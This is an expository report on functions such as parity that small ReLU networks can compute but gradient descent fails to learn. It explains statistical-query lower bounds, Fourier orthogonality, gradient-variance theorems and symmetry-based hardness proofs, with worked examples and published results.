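# Functions that small neural networks can compute but gradient descent cannot learn

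## Computing a function and learning it from examples

A neural network is a formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Training is the search for weights that make the formula fit a set of examples, and it is almost always done by gradient descent. For some functions, there is a small network that computes every answer correctly, but gradient descent starting from ordinary random weights does not reach it, or any other network that does as well, in a feasible number of steps.

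The standard example is parity, the function that determines whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) treats such functions as a test for theories of deep learning. A theory of why networks learn practical tasks well fails this test if it also implies that they can learn parity. Since networks learn these tasks but not parity, the tasks must have some property that parity lacks.

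### Networks, losses and gradient descent

A feed-forward network passes its input through one or more layers of units. Each hidden unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (its bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero: [z]+ = max(z, 0). With one hidden layer of m units, the network computes

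N(x) = u₁[w₁·x + b₁]+ + … + uₘ[wₘ·x + bₘ]+

where x is the list of inputs, wⱼ holds the input weights of unit j, bⱼ is its bias and uⱼ is the weight on its output.

The nonlinearity is necessary. Without it, the layers collapse into a single weighted sum plus a constant, as Zhao (2026) shows in *From Approximation to Emergence*. Any such function f of two bits satisfies f(0,0) + f(1,1) = f(0,1) + f(1,0), but for the parity of two bits, also known as XOR, the left side is 0 and the right side is 2. A perceptron, a single unit that compares a weighted sum with a threshold, cannot compute XOR either, because its weighted sums satisfy the same identity, and two sums below the threshold cannot have the same total as two sums above it. This has been known for decades, and *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (2026) notes that parity, the many-bit version of XOR, is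 still the classic example of a difficult function.

A loss measures how wrong a prediction is, for instance by the squared difference between the network's output and the correct label. The goal is a low average loss over the whole distribution of inputs, but training can only measure the loss on examples. Gradient descent computes how the average loss on those examples would respond to a small change in each weight, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) reduces the computation by estimating that direction from a few examples at a time. Bottou and Bousquet's *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* analyses a version that uses a single random example per step; in practice a step usually averages over a batch. The starting weights are random, commonly independent draws from a normal distribution, because hidden units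 that started identical would receive identical updates and stay identical.

The usual standard for successful learning is "probably approximately correct", or PAC, learning, which goes back to Leslie Valiant's work of 1984. The target is one function from a fixed class, and the learner knows the class but not which function was picked. It receives inputs drawn independently from some distribution, each labeled with the target's value, and must return a predictor that disagrees with the target on at most a fraction ε of fresh inputs. The learner need not recover the target's own formula. It may fail with a small probability δ, since an unlucky sample can mislead any learner. Learning is efficient if the time and the number of examples grow at most as a fixed power of the input size, of 1/ε and of 1/δ. For parity, the distribution is nearly always the uniform one, in which every bit is a fair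 coin flip.

### A small network for parity

Parity depends on the bits only through a count: how many of the bits in the chosen set are 1. A hidden unit can take that count directly, with weight 1 on each bit in the set and weight 0 on all the others. For three bits with s ones among them, a network with three hidden units produces the parity as

[s]+ − 2[s − 1]+ + 2[s − 2]+

and there are only four cases to check:

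| s | [s]+ | −2[s − 1]+ | +2[s − 2]+ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | −4 | 2 | 1 |

Plotted against s, the output is a zigzag. The first unit gives it a slope of 1. The second unit switches on at s = 1 and changes the slope to −1, and the third switches on at s = 2 and changes it back to 1. Each further bit needs one more unit, with coefficients alternating between −2 and +2, so k units are enough for k bits.

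Writing the bits as +1 and −1, with −1 standing for a 1, is often more convenient. The parity over a set S, written p_S(x), is then the product of the bits in S, and it is −1 when the number of 1s is odd. That number is still a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, so the hidden units work as before. The network now has to compute 1 minus twice the zigzag, and one extra unit, with zero input weights and a bias of 1, supplies the constant. So k + 1 hidden ReLU units compute any parity over k bits exactly, however many irrelevant bits the input contains. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) proves this with slightly different weights and shows that they stay modest, with the square root of the sum of their squares at most 6k^(3/2).

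A more flexible construction, in Liang and Lin's lecture notes *Lower Bounds in Statistical Query model* (2022), uses up to 3(k + 1) ReLU units. Three units make a spike that equals 1 at one value of the count and 0 at every other whole number. Adding the spikes with alternating signs gives parity, and other coefficients give any other function of the count.

A network with enough units can compute any function of n bits, so these networks are remarkable only for being small. With bits written as ±1, the unit [a·x − n + 1]+ equals 1 when the input x is exactly a and 0 for every other input, so a network with one such unit per possible input can act as a lookup table. The table may need 2ⁿ units, which is too many to store when n is 100. A network can compute the parity of 100 bits with 101 units.

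### Why distinct parities are uncorrelated

The Fourier coefficient of a function g at a set S is the average of g(x)·p_S(x) over uniformly random bits. In other words, it is the correlation between g and the parity over S. For a function with values ±1, a coefficient of 1 means that g is that parity, and a coefficient of 0 means that the two agree on exactly half of the inputs. Two bits are enough to see how parities behave:

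| x₁ | x₂ | x₁x₂ (XOR) | AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

The first three columns are the parities over {1}, over {2} and over both bits. The correlation between the first two is the average of x₁x₂, which is (1 − 1 − 1 + 1)/4 = 0. The correlation between x₁ and XOR is the average of x₁·x₁x₂. Since x₁² = 1, this product is just x₂, which averages to 0. The same argument gives a correlation of 0 between x₂ and XOR. AND has a correlation of (1 + 1 − 1 + 1)/4 = 1/2 with x₁, and the same with x₂, so a learner that looks at one bit at a time learns something about AND but nothing about XOR.

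Liang and Lin give the general argument. In the product of two parities, any bit that belongs to both sets appears squared and so contributes a factor of 1. The product is therefore the parity of the bits that belong to exactly one of the sets. If the sets differ, there is at least one such bit. It is +1 and −1 equally often whatever the values of the other bits, so the product averages to zero.

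A learner therefore gains no accuracy from finding only some of the bits in a parity. Suppose the target is a parity over ten bits and the learner has identified nine of them. The parity of those nine matches the label half of the time, no better than random guessing. Tesauro and Janssens (1988) noted in *Scaling Relationships in Back-propagation Learning* that, for the parity of all n input bits, no smaller group of inputs gives any information about the answer.

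These correlations appear directly in the gradient. Shoshani and Shamir use a simple loss, the negative of the average of N(x)·p_S(x), which is 0 for a network whose weights are all zero and −1 for one that computes the parity. The derivative of this loss with respect to a hidden unit's bias is, up to sign, the unit's output weight times the average of p_S(x) over all inputs, counting inputs that leave the unit off as 0. That average is a Fourier coefficient of the unit's on/off pattern. If a random unit's pattern has almost no correlation with the target parity, the gradient gives almost no indication of which way to move the bias. Hardness proofs often generalise this point by modelling gradient descent as a method that learns about the target only through statistical queries, which return approximate averages.

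### Where the error comes from

When a trained network predicts badly, the fault can lie in different places. Bottou and Bousquet split the excess loss of a trained model, meaning its expected loss above that of the best predictor of any kind, into three terms:

- **Approximation error**: the gap between the best predictor of any kind and the best one in the chosen family, such as networks of a certain size. It is large when no small network comes close to the target.
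- **Estimation error**: the further loss from choosing the member of the family that fits a finite sample best, when another member would do better on the whole distribution. More examples reduce it.
- **Optimization error**: the further loss because the training algorithm stops at weights that are not the best fit even to the sample. Here the search itself has failed.

For parity, the construction above eliminates the first term. The second is also small. Because parities are orthogonal, any wrong parity disagrees with the target on half of all inputs, so each random example rules it out with probability 1/2. There are fewer than 2ⁿ wrong parities, so after n + 10 examples the expected number that still fit the data is below 2⁻¹⁰, about one in a thousand. For 100 bits, 110 labelled examples therefore almost certainly single out the right parity among all parities on those bits. The functions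 in this report are hard to learn because gradient descent fails to find the right weights.

Bottou and Bousquet assume that the loss is a convex function of the weights, shaped like a bowl with one lowest point. Under their conditions, SGD comes within ρ of the minimum after a number of steps proportional to 1/ρ, so more training time reduces the optimization error at a known rate. The loss of a ReLU network is not convex in its weights, and no general guarantee of this kind exists for it.

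The 1988 experiment of Tesauro and Janssens comes close to isolating the search. They trained networks on the parity of n bits, for n from 2 to 8, with 2n hidden units, although n would have been enough. The training set contained all 2ⁿ inputs, so there was nothing left to estimate. Training continued until the output was within 0.1 of the correct answer on every input, or until a cutoff. The average training time grew roughly as 4ⁿ, from 95 presentations of an example at n = 2 to 4,100 at n = 5 and roughly 500,000 at n = 8. Part of this growth comes from the design, since each pass through the training set takes 2ⁿ presentations, but the number of passes also rose, from 24 to about 2,000. Tesauro and Janssens put the figures for seven and eight bits within 50 per cent and did not tune the settings for them. They also acknowledged that seven small values of n cannot establish an exponential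 law.

Consistent with this, *Spectral Higher-Order Neural Networks Have Sharp Expressivity Bounds* (2026) reports more recent tests on parities of up to 17 bits, in which ordinary networks with the capacity to represent the parity apparently did not learn it. Adding units helped, but it also enlarged the set of functions the network could represent, so the tests do not clearly separate the effect of easier training from that of greater capacity.

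Tesauro and Janssens described the runs that they abandoned as stuck in local minima, and *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) raises the possibility that a rugged loss landscape hides the best weights from gradient descent. Furman and colleagues show that saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss is lower nearby, can also make learning hard in practice, even without bad local minima. They study tree tensor networks, which combine their inputs along the branches of a tree through maps that are linear in each input separately. These models can represent every parity, and for any target that such a model can represent, every local minimum is a global one, subject to a condition on the size of the weights. For the parity of n inputs, however, they find a saddle around a half-learned solution where the loss is so flat that the first term that allows descent has an order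 of at least n/2. The proof does not carry over to ReLU networks.

The gap between what a network can compute and what training finds also affects what we can expect larger training runs to reach, and the possible limits need separate names. The *Bayes optimum* is the lowest expected loss that any predictor can reach on a given distribution. The *compute-bounded optimum* is the lowest expected loss that any network of a given size can reach, regardless of how its weights were chosen. The *learnability-bounded optimum* is the lowest expected loss that a permitted kind of training reaches with given data and time, over a class of possible targets.

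## Parity of an unknown set of bits

With n + 10 random labelled examples, it is almost always possible to identify the hidden set S among the 2ⁿ possible sets, but trying the sets one by one would take far too long for n = 100. The method taught in school for solving simultaneous equations is much faster.

### Solving for the set

Let the bits of an input be z₁ to zₙ, each 0 or 1, and let cᵢ be 1 if bit i belongs to S and 0 if it does not. The label is 0 if c₁z₁ + … + cₙzₙ is even and 1 if it is odd. The learner knows the z's and the label, so each example gives a linear equation in the unknown c's over the field with two elements, where 1 + 1 = 0 and adding is the same as subtracting. Gaussian elimination works there as it does with ordinary numbers, by repeatedly adding one equation to another to cancel an unknown.

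Here are five examples with four bits:

| Input z₁z₂z₃z₄ | Label | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1 | c₁ + c₂ = 1 |
| 0110 | 1 | c₂ + c₃ = 1 |
| 0111 | 0 | c₂ + c₃ + c₄ = 0 |
| 1011 | 1 | c₁ + c₃ + c₄ = 1 |
| 0101 | 1 | c₂ + c₄ = 1 |

Adding the second and third equations gives c₄ = 1. Adding the first and second gives c₁ + c₃ = 0, so c₁ and c₃ are equal. The fourth equation, c₁ + c₃ + c₄ = 1, already follows from these two results. After four examples, two sets still fit, {1, 3, 4} and {2, 4}. The fifth equation gives c₂ = 0, so c₁ = 1 and c₃ = 1, and the hidden set is {1, 3, 4}.

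The learner needs slightly more than n examples because some equations are redundant in this way. Four random examples determine four unknowns only about 31 per cent of the time, but once there are a few more examples than unknowns, each further example roughly halves the chance of failure. Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, put the requirement at n plus a term of order log n. For n = 100 and 110 examples, elimination takes around a million single-bit additions, which is trivial for a computer.

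The method requires every label to be correct, since a few wrong labels make the equations contradict one another. For labels with random errors, *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (2000) gives an algorithm, but its running time is only slightly below exponential.

### Learning from averages

Kearns (1998) also started from random errors in labels. In *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries*, he looked for learning methods that work despite such errors, and found them by letting the learner request only averages over examples, never individual examples.

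A statistical query consists of a tolerance τ and a function q(x, y) of an input and its label, with values between −1 and 1. The learner receives an answer that can be any number within τ of the average of q(x, y) over the whole distribution of labelled examples. Kearns used functions with values 0 and 1, so that the average is a probability, but this changes only constants. For example, the average of q(x, y) = y·x₁ is the correlation between the label and the first bit, which is 1/2 for the AND of two bits and 0 for their XOR.

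A learner in this model counts as efficient if the number of queries and 1/τ both grow no faster than a fixed power of n, and if each q is quick to compute. The condition on τ limits how many examples it takes to answer a query. Anyone with access to examples can answer a query by averaging q over a sample, and an average over m examples has a typical error of at most 1/√m. A tolerance of 0.001 therefore corresponds to about a million examples, and a tolerance of 2⁻ⁿ to about 4ⁿ.

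Kearns proved that any class that is efficiently learnable from statistical queries is also efficiently learnable from examples with random label errors. He also found that practically every class with a known efficient learning algorithm had one that used only statistical queries, with the notable exception of parity.

Gradient descent fits the model because a gradient is an average. Take the squared loss ½(N(x) − y)² and a single weight w, and let g(x) be the derivative of the network's output N(x) with respect to w. The derivative of the average loss is

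average of N(x)·g(x) − average of y·g(x)

The first average does not involve the labels, so a learner that knows the input distribution can compute it without a query. The second is the correlation between the label and g, a function the learner can compute from the current weights. If |g(x)| never exceeds B, then y·g(x)/B is a valid query, and an answer with tolerance τ gives the derivative to within Bτ. One step of gradient descent on a network with a million weights therefore takes a million queries. The same method works for other losses if the derivative for a single example is bounded. Furman and colleagues use this translation to apply Kearns's theorem to neural networks.

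### The lower bound

Suppose that the inputs are uniformly random, and write bits and labels as +1 and −1, so that y = p_S(x). Since y takes only two values, every query splits into a part without the label and a part proportional to it:

q(x, y) = a(x) + y·b(x)

where a(x) = [q(x, 1) + q(x, −1)]/2 and b(x) = [q(x, 1) − q(x, −1)]/2. Substituting y = 1 and y = −1 confirms this. The average of a(x), call it A, is the same for every hidden set. The average of p_S(x)·b(x) is by definition the Fourier coefficient of b at S, written b̂(S). The correct answer to the query is therefore A + b̂(S), and the hidden set affects it only through that one coefficient.

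Few of these coefficients can be large. There are as many parities as there are inputs, 2ⁿ of each, and the parities are mutually uncorrelated, so they form a basis: b is a weighted sum of parities, and the weights are its Fourier coefficients. Now square b and take the average. The cross terms vanish, and the square of a parity is always 1, which leaves

sum of b̂(S)² over all sets S = average of b(x)² ≤ 1

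This is Parseval's identity. For example, the AND of two bits has an average of 1/2, a correlation of 1/2 with each of x₁ and x₂, and a correlation of −1/2 with x₁x₂, so the four squares add up to 1. A query can put the whole sum on one set, by taking b to be a parity, or spread it over many. If the sum is spread evenly over all 2ⁿ sets, each coefficient has a magnitude of only 2^(−n/2).

Next, suppose the learner receives the answer A to every query, as if the coefficient were zero. This answer is valid for every set whose coefficient is at most τ in size. If k sets have larger coefficients, the squares of those coefficients add up to more than kτ², so k must be less than 1/τ². Each such answer therefore eliminates fewer than 1/τ² sets. Choosing queries based on earlier answers does not help the learner, because it could have computed those answers itself. After Q queries, more than 2ⁿ −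 Q/τ² sets are still consistent with the answers.

At the end the learner has to commit to one predictor. Two different parities disagree on half of all inputs, so a predictor that is wrong on less than a quarter of inputs for one of them is wrong on more than a quarter for the other. To guarantee an error below 1/4, the learner must eliminate every set but one, which takes more than

τ²(2ⁿ − 1)

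queries. Settling for less accuracy barely lowers this number. A predictor that is right 51 per cent of the time has a correlation of 0.02 with the label, and by Parseval's identity it can have that much correlation with at most 1/0.02² = 2,500 parities. Random choices by the learner do not rescue it either. If someone draws the hidden set at random, the chance of success with an error below 1/4 is at most about Q/(2ⁿτ²), whatever coins the learner tosses.

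With τ = 0.001 and n = 50, there are about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ sets and the learner needs about 10⁹ queries. Gradient descent can feasibly make that many, since a network with a million weights makes 10⁹ queries in a thousand steps. With n = 100, the learner needs about 1.3 × 10²⁴ queries, and the same network would need more than 10¹⁸ steps.

A smaller tolerance τ reduces the number of queries, but each answer then takes more examples, about 1/τ². A learner that draws a fresh sample for every query therefore uses roughly 2ⁿ examples in total, whatever the tolerance. For 100 bits, that is about 10³⁰ examples, compared with 110 for Gaussian elimination.

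Kearns himself derived the same count by fixing a query and choosing the hidden set at random. For any two different inputs, neither of them all zeros, a random parity produces each of the four possible pairs of labels equally often. The two labels therefore behave like independent coin flips, and Kearns used this to show that the variance of the correct answer across parities is at most 1/2ⁿ⁺². Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be far from its mean, then implies that the mean is a valid answer for all but about 1/(4τ²) sets. The factor of 4 arises because his queries have a range half as wide.

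Neither proof depends on an unproven conjecture about computation. Even with unlimited computation between queries, the learner would still lack the information it needs. Kearns also concluded from this that a class can require few individual examples but an enormous number of queries. The number of examples needed depends on the class's Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For parities, this dimension is proportional to n, but the number of queries needed is exponential in n.

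### The SQ dimension

The argument uses only two facts about parities, that there are many of them and that they are uncorrelated. *Weakly Learning DNF and Characterizing Statistical Query Learning Using Fourier Analysis* (Blum, Furst and colleagues, 1994) extended it to arbitrary classes of functions, using a quantity now known as the SQ dimension. For a given class and input distribution, the SQ dimension is the largest d such that the class contains d functions whose pairwise correlations are all at most 1/d in absolute value. The survey *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) uses this definition; the original, as Liang and Lin give it, has a stricter threshold of 1/d³.

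According to the survey, a learner with tolerance 1/d^(1/3) needs at least (d^(1/3) − 1)/2 queries. For the class of all parities, d is 2ⁿ, and this bound agrees with the direct count to within a factor of about two. For 100 bits, the bound is about five billion queries, each with an error of at most about 10⁻¹⁰.

If the learner already knows that S has exactly k members, the only candidates are the sets of k bits out of n. For three bits out of 100, there are 161,700 such sets. At a tolerance of 0.001, the lower bound is less than one query, so it doesn't rule out learning.

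Blum and colleagues also proved a partial converse. If a class contains only polynomially many nearly uncorrelated functions, some polynomial-time algorithm can learn to predict any function in the class at least slightly better than chance. The algorithm starts with a largest possible collection of nearly uncorrelated functions from the class. Any target outside the collection must correlate noticeably with at least one member, or it could be added. The algorithm queries the correlation of the label with each member and returns the member with the strongest correlation, negated if that correlation is negative. Blum and colleagues call the algorithm "possibly non-uniform" because it needs the collection in advance, and the collection may be difficult to compute.

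The lower bound also applies to more ordinary-looking classes, such as decision trees, which test one bit at a time and branch on the result. A tree with n leaves can compute the parity of any log₂ n bits, and the number of ways to choose those bits from an n-bit input grows faster than any fixed power of n. With 1,024 bits, there are more than 10²³ sets of ten. Blum and colleagues concluded that no efficient statistical-query algorithm can learn decision trees even slightly better than chance on uniformly random inputs. The result covers ID3, a well-known practical method for growing decision trees, and its variants.

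### How little the gradient depends on the target

Counting every derivative as a separate query is crude, because a wider network then makes more queries per step, which might suggest that width alone could overcome the bound. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) avoided this by treating the gradient as a whole. They fixed the weights of a network, drew the target at random from a class H of mutually uncorrelated functions, and calculated how much the population gradient changes with the target.

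Their theorem bounds the average squared distance between the gradient for a random target and the mean gradient over all targets. That distance is at most

G² / |H|

where |H| is the number of functions in the class and G² is the average, over inputs, of the squared length of the gradient of the network's output. The theorem holds for the squared loss and for losses that depend on the product y·N(x) and change no faster than that product does. The proof for the squared loss takes only a few lines. The label enters each component of the gradient through the correlation between the target and a function g, just as before. For any one g, the squared correlations with all the functions in H add up to at most the average of g(x)², so their mean over a random target is at most that average divided by |H|. Adding up the components gives the result. The architecture and the number of weights matter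 only through G.

For the class of all parities, |H| = 2ⁿ, so the gradient typically differs from its mean by no more than G/2^(n/2). This is G/32,768 at n = 30 and about 10⁻¹⁵ G at n = 100. The gradient therefore points in almost exactly the same direction whichever parity produced the labels. For the squared loss, that direction is given by the gradient without its label term, which is the gradient of the average of ½N(x)². Following it shrinks the network's output towards zero, the best prediction for a learner that knows nothing about S.

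Estimating the gradient from a batch of m examples adds noise of order G/√m to the label term. The batch needs about 2ⁿ examples for the dependence on S to stand out from this noise, which is about a billion at n = 30.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also tested the theorem's setting in an experiment. They drew a hidden set at random and trained a network with one hidden layer of 10n ReLU units, several times more than it needs to represent any parity on n bits. They used the hinge loss, which is zero once the output has the correct sign and a size of at least 1. As n increased, the accuracy after a fixed number of iterations fell, and at around n = 30 the network did no better than random guessing within what they considered a reasonable time. At that size the network has 300 hidden units and about 9,600 weights, while Gaussian elimination would solve the same problem from about 40 examples.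 The experiment covers only one type of network and does not show whether much longer training would have succeeded. Still, the failure occurs at a size where the theorem implies that the gradient carries very little information about the hidden set.

They took the results as evidence against the usual explanations at the time, bad local minima and saddle points, and attributed the failure to gradients that carry too little information. The saddle points that Furman and colleagues later found for parity in tree tensor networks do not contradict this, because the gradient also carries almost no information where the loss is almost perfectly flat.

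The effect also occurs with continuous inputs. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite an earlier theorem by Shamir about targets of the form ψ(v·x), where ψ is a known periodic function, such as a cosine, and v is an unknown vector of known length. For inputs from a smooth distribution, such as a Gaussian, the variation of the gradient with v shrinks exponentially as the number of inputs and the length of v grow together.

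### Inexact answers and individual parities

The lower bound depends on the answers being inexact. With exact answers, n queries would be enough to find S. For each i, the learner could ask for the average of a function that equals y on the input where only bit i is 1, and 0 on every other input. The answer is −2⁻ⁿ if i belongs to S and +2⁻ⁿ if it does not, so its sign shows whether i belongs to S. Blum and colleagues remark that a tolerance of zero would let the learner at least ask for the label of any input it chooses. Even a tolerance of 2⁻ⁿ prevents the learner from finding S with these queries, because each of them can then be answered with 0.

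The proof also allows worst-case errors, which always pull the answer back to A. Errors from random sampling are not chosen this way, but *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* reports a similar theorem for "honest" queries, whose answers come from random samples. Yang proved it in 2005, and Feldman and colleagues strengthened it in 2017.

The more serious gap is that the argument concerns gradients averaged over inputs, while SGD with small batches changes the weights in response to particular inputs and their labels, which are also what Gaussian elimination uses. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the argument of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues does not prove that SGD fails on parities, and that SGD can learn them with small enough batches and specially prepared initial weights. Hardness results for SGD therefore need further conditions,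 such as limits on the precision of the gradient and on the batch size. Abbe and Sandon prove that full gradient descent fails with only exponentially small random noise in each gradient. Noise of that size in the labels would not affect Gaussian elimination.

A second limitation is that the theorem applies to the class of parities and does not show that any particular parity is hard. Each algorithm fails to learn most parities. With a million queries of tolerance 0.001, an algorithm can succeed on at most about 10¹² of the 10¹⁵ parities on 50 bits, or one in a thousand. But every parity is easy for some algorithm. An algorithm that always returns the parity of the first 20 bits, for example, learns that function without making any queries. Abbe and Sandon point out that the same is true of networks, since training for any one target that a small network can compute could start from weights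 that already compute it. A proof that gradient descent fails on one particular parity therefore has to assume something about the initial weights, for instance that they are random and have the same distribution for every input.

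## Parity of all the bits

The parity of all n input bits is a single fixed function, so there is no hidden set of bits to find. A program can compute it by flipping one stored bit each time it reads a 1. The lower bound for statistical queries depends on how many candidate parities remain after each answer, so it gives no useful bound when there is only one candidate. Standard training still fails, and according to Shoshani and Shamir, the full parity is in practice no easier for gradient methods than parities over fewer bits.

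A program that always returns the parity of all the bits succeeds trivially. A useful theorem therefore has to specify the network, the distribution of the initial weights, the loss and the update rule, and all of these should resemble what people use when they know nothing about the target.

### What symmetry can prove

Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022), in *On the non-universality of deep learning*, used the hardness of a class of functions to show that a single function is hard. If the weights on the inputs start as independent draws from one distribution, training does not favor any input over another, because reordering the inputs only reorders the weights. A network is therefore as likely to learn the parity of the first 25 of 50 bits as the parity of any other 25. There are about 1.26 × 10¹⁴ sets of 25 bits, enough for a lower bound on the whole class to apply.

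Their bound depends on a quantity C, the alignment. To calculate it, take any one function, normalised to have an average square of 1, and average its squared correlation with all the reordered versions of the target. C is the largest value that any choice of function can achieve. For a parity over k of n bits, C is 1 divided by the number of sets of size k. Suppose that gradient descent takes T steps of size η, clips the network's gradients to length R and adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation τ to each weight at each step. The probability that it improves on the squared loss of a constant zero output by more than ε is at most

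ηR√(TC)/(2τ) + C/ε

For 25 bits out of 50, with a million steps, ηR = τ and ε = 0.01, this is less than one in 20,000.

The bound weakens as the set approaches the full input. Out of 50 bits, there are 19,600 sets of 47, the same as for sets of three, but only 50 sets of 49 and one set of 50. For the set of 50, C = 1 and the bound gives no information. If the initial weights are symmetric around zero, training also treats each bit and its negation alike, but negating bits either leaves the full parity unchanged or flips its sign. Rotating Gaussian weights also leaves their distribution unchanged, but this symmetry cannot be used in the theorem for bit strings, because a rotated bit string is usually no longer a bit string.

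Abbe and Boix-Adserà used these symmetries to characterise which functions fully connected networks with independent, symmetric initial weights can learn to predict at least slightly better than a constant guess. Some such network can do this efficiently if and only if the target has a non-negligible Fourier coefficient on a set that contains or omits at most a fixed number of bits as n grows. One hidden layer is enough in every learnable case, so extra depth does not enlarge the set of functions that networks can learn in this weak sense.

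Gradient descent can learn the full parity, so symmetry alone cannot explain why ordinary training fails on it. The proof uses initial weights of +1 and −1 and an unusual nonlinearity that equals 1 for sums between −0.5 and 1.5 and 0 elsewhere. Earlier experiments had suggested that training fails with Gaussian initial weights, but Abbe and Boix-Adserà left open whether this could be proved.

The symmetry argument does work for some other functions of the number of +1 bits. One of their examples outputs 0 if that number is even, 1 if it leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and −1 if it leaves a remainder of 3. Reordering the inputs does not change this function, but negating some of them produces so many different functions that the alignment is at most 2⁻ⁿ. For the sum of the bits modulo 8, they also proved a result for SGD on single examples with noisy labels. The proof assumes that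 no efficient algorithm can learn parities from noisy labels, which has not been proven.

### Gaussian initial weights

Shoshani and Shamir proved that training from Gaussian weights fails for any fixed parity over enough bits, including the parity of all the bits. Their network has one hidden layer of m ReLU units, and every weight and bias starts as an independent normal draw with standard deviation σ. Each step follows the exact population gradient and then adds fresh Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation. The loss is again the correlation loss, which is the negative correlation with the parity, and a loss of 0 means no progress.

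The theorem applies to a parity over k of n bits if n is at least 30 and

k ≥ 72 ln(6mnσ) and k ≥ 72 ln(5mnσ²(T + 1))

After T steps of size η, the loss is then within e^(−k/18) of zero, except with probability at most

(η√T/(2σ) + T + 2)·e^(−k/18)

The central lemma concerns a single hidden unit. Ignoring its bias, the unit is on when w·x > 0. Let c(w) be the correlation between this on/off pattern, written as 1 and 0, and the parity. Correlations of this kind determine the gradient. For Gaussian weights w, the lemma states that

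average of c(w)² < 6e^(−k/4)

The proof begins by writing the square as an average over two independent inputs, x and y:

average of p_S(x)·p_S(y)·Pr(w·x > 0 and w·y > 0)

A Gaussian vector is equally likely to point in any direction, so the probability in this expression depends only on the angle θ between x and y, and equals (π − θ)/(2π). Since cos θ = x·y/n, this probability is a power series in x·y/n.

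Now let zᵢ = xᵢyᵢ, so that the zᵢ are again uniformly random bits. The product of the two parities is p_S(z), and x·y is the sum z₁ + … + zₙ. Expanding the jth power of that sum gives products of at most j different bits, and no such product correlates with a parity over more than j bits. Every term of the series below order k is therefore zero. Shoshani and Shamir show that the remaining terms are exponentially small.

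Some weights give a much larger correlation than this average. If n is odd and all the weights equal 1, the unit is on when more than half of the bits are +1, and its correlation with the full parity shrinks only like 1/√n. For 101 bits this correlation is about 0.04, while by the lemma the root mean square correlation for Gaussian weights is below 0.00001. The parity changes sign each time the number of +1 bits goes up by one, so the contributions of neighbouring counts to the correlation largely cancel. When the weights are equal, the unit's threshold falls exactly between two counts, which leaves part of the sum uncancelled. A unit with Gaussian weights is on for some inputs and off for others at most counts, so it has no sharp threshold between counts.

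Showing that the gradient is small for most weights is not enough, because training might still reach one of these exceptions, where it is large. Shoshani and Shamir rule this out with an altered version of training that replaces every gradient shorter than e^(−k/18) with zero. Because the noise masks such short gradients, this change affects the probability of any outcome by at most η√T·e^(−k/18)/(2σ).

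The altered process is a pure random walk until it enters a region with larger gradients. A random walk that starts from Gaussian weights has a Gaussian position at every step, so the lemma limits the chance of being in such a region at any given step to e^(−k/18). The chance of entering one at any point during the run is therefore at most (T + 1)·e^(−k/18). If the walk never enters such a region, its endpoint is a network with random weights, and the chance that this network has a noticeable correlation with the parity is at most e^(−k/18). The three contributions add up to the failure probability in the theorem.

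This argument works only if the weights keep a distribution with no preferred direction, so the theorem uses the correlation loss. The squared loss adds the average of N(x)², which makes the hidden units interact and can destroy the symmetry. For a single ReLU unit without a bias, however, this average is half the squared length of w, and gradient descent on it only shrinks w towards zero. Shoshani and Shamir therefore also prove a squared-loss result for one unit. When k is even and at least 4, a single unit with the right sign and weights can reduce the loss from 1 to at most 1 − 1/(8k²). For large k, noisy gradient descent leaves the loss exponentially close to 1 unless it runs for exponentially many steps. Hardness for a full hidden layer with the squared loss remains open.

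### How many bits the theorem needs

For a network with 1,000 hidden units, 3,000 input bits, σ = 1 and a million training steps, 5mnσ²(T + 1) is about 1.5 × 10¹³, and its natural logarithm is about 30.34. Multiplying by 72 gives just under 2,185, so the theorem covers parities over 2,185 or more of the 3,000 bits.

Training fails at far smaller sizes. In an experiment by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, networks did no better than guessing on random parities of about 30 bits. At k = 30, the factor e^(−k/18) is only about 0.19, so multiplying it by a million steps gives a useless bound on the probability. At k = 2,185, the theorem keeps the loss within about 2 × 10⁻⁵³ of zero, which is far stronger than needed. The large threshold therefore comes from generous constants in the proof. The theorem explains why the difficulty grows exponentially, but it does not predict the size at which training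 fails.

The noise is also larger than in ordinary training. With σ = 1, a random walk of a million steps multiplies the typical size of the weights by 1,000. Setting σ = 0.001 reduces both the noise and the initial weights and lowers the threshold to about 1,190 bits.

The proof also doesn't cover SGD. Small batches add noise to the gradient too, but that noise depends on the current weights and is stronger in some directions than others. Shoshani and Shamir conjecture that parities are hard for SGD on a very broad class of networks. The conjecture can't extend to all networks and initial weights, because specially constructed initial weights can make SGD carry out Gaussian elimination, which can learn parities.

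### Starting from +1 and −1

Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, proved both a failure and a success for networks with one hidden ReLU layer and the correlation loss. With Gaussian initial weights, noisy gradient descent on the parity of at least half the bits exceeds an accuracy of 1/2 by at most an exponentially small amount. This holds if the numbers of units and steps grow more slowly than exponentially in n, and the noise can be far smaller than the initial weights. The theorem is therefore closer to ordinary training than Shoshani and Shamir's, but it gives no explicit constants.

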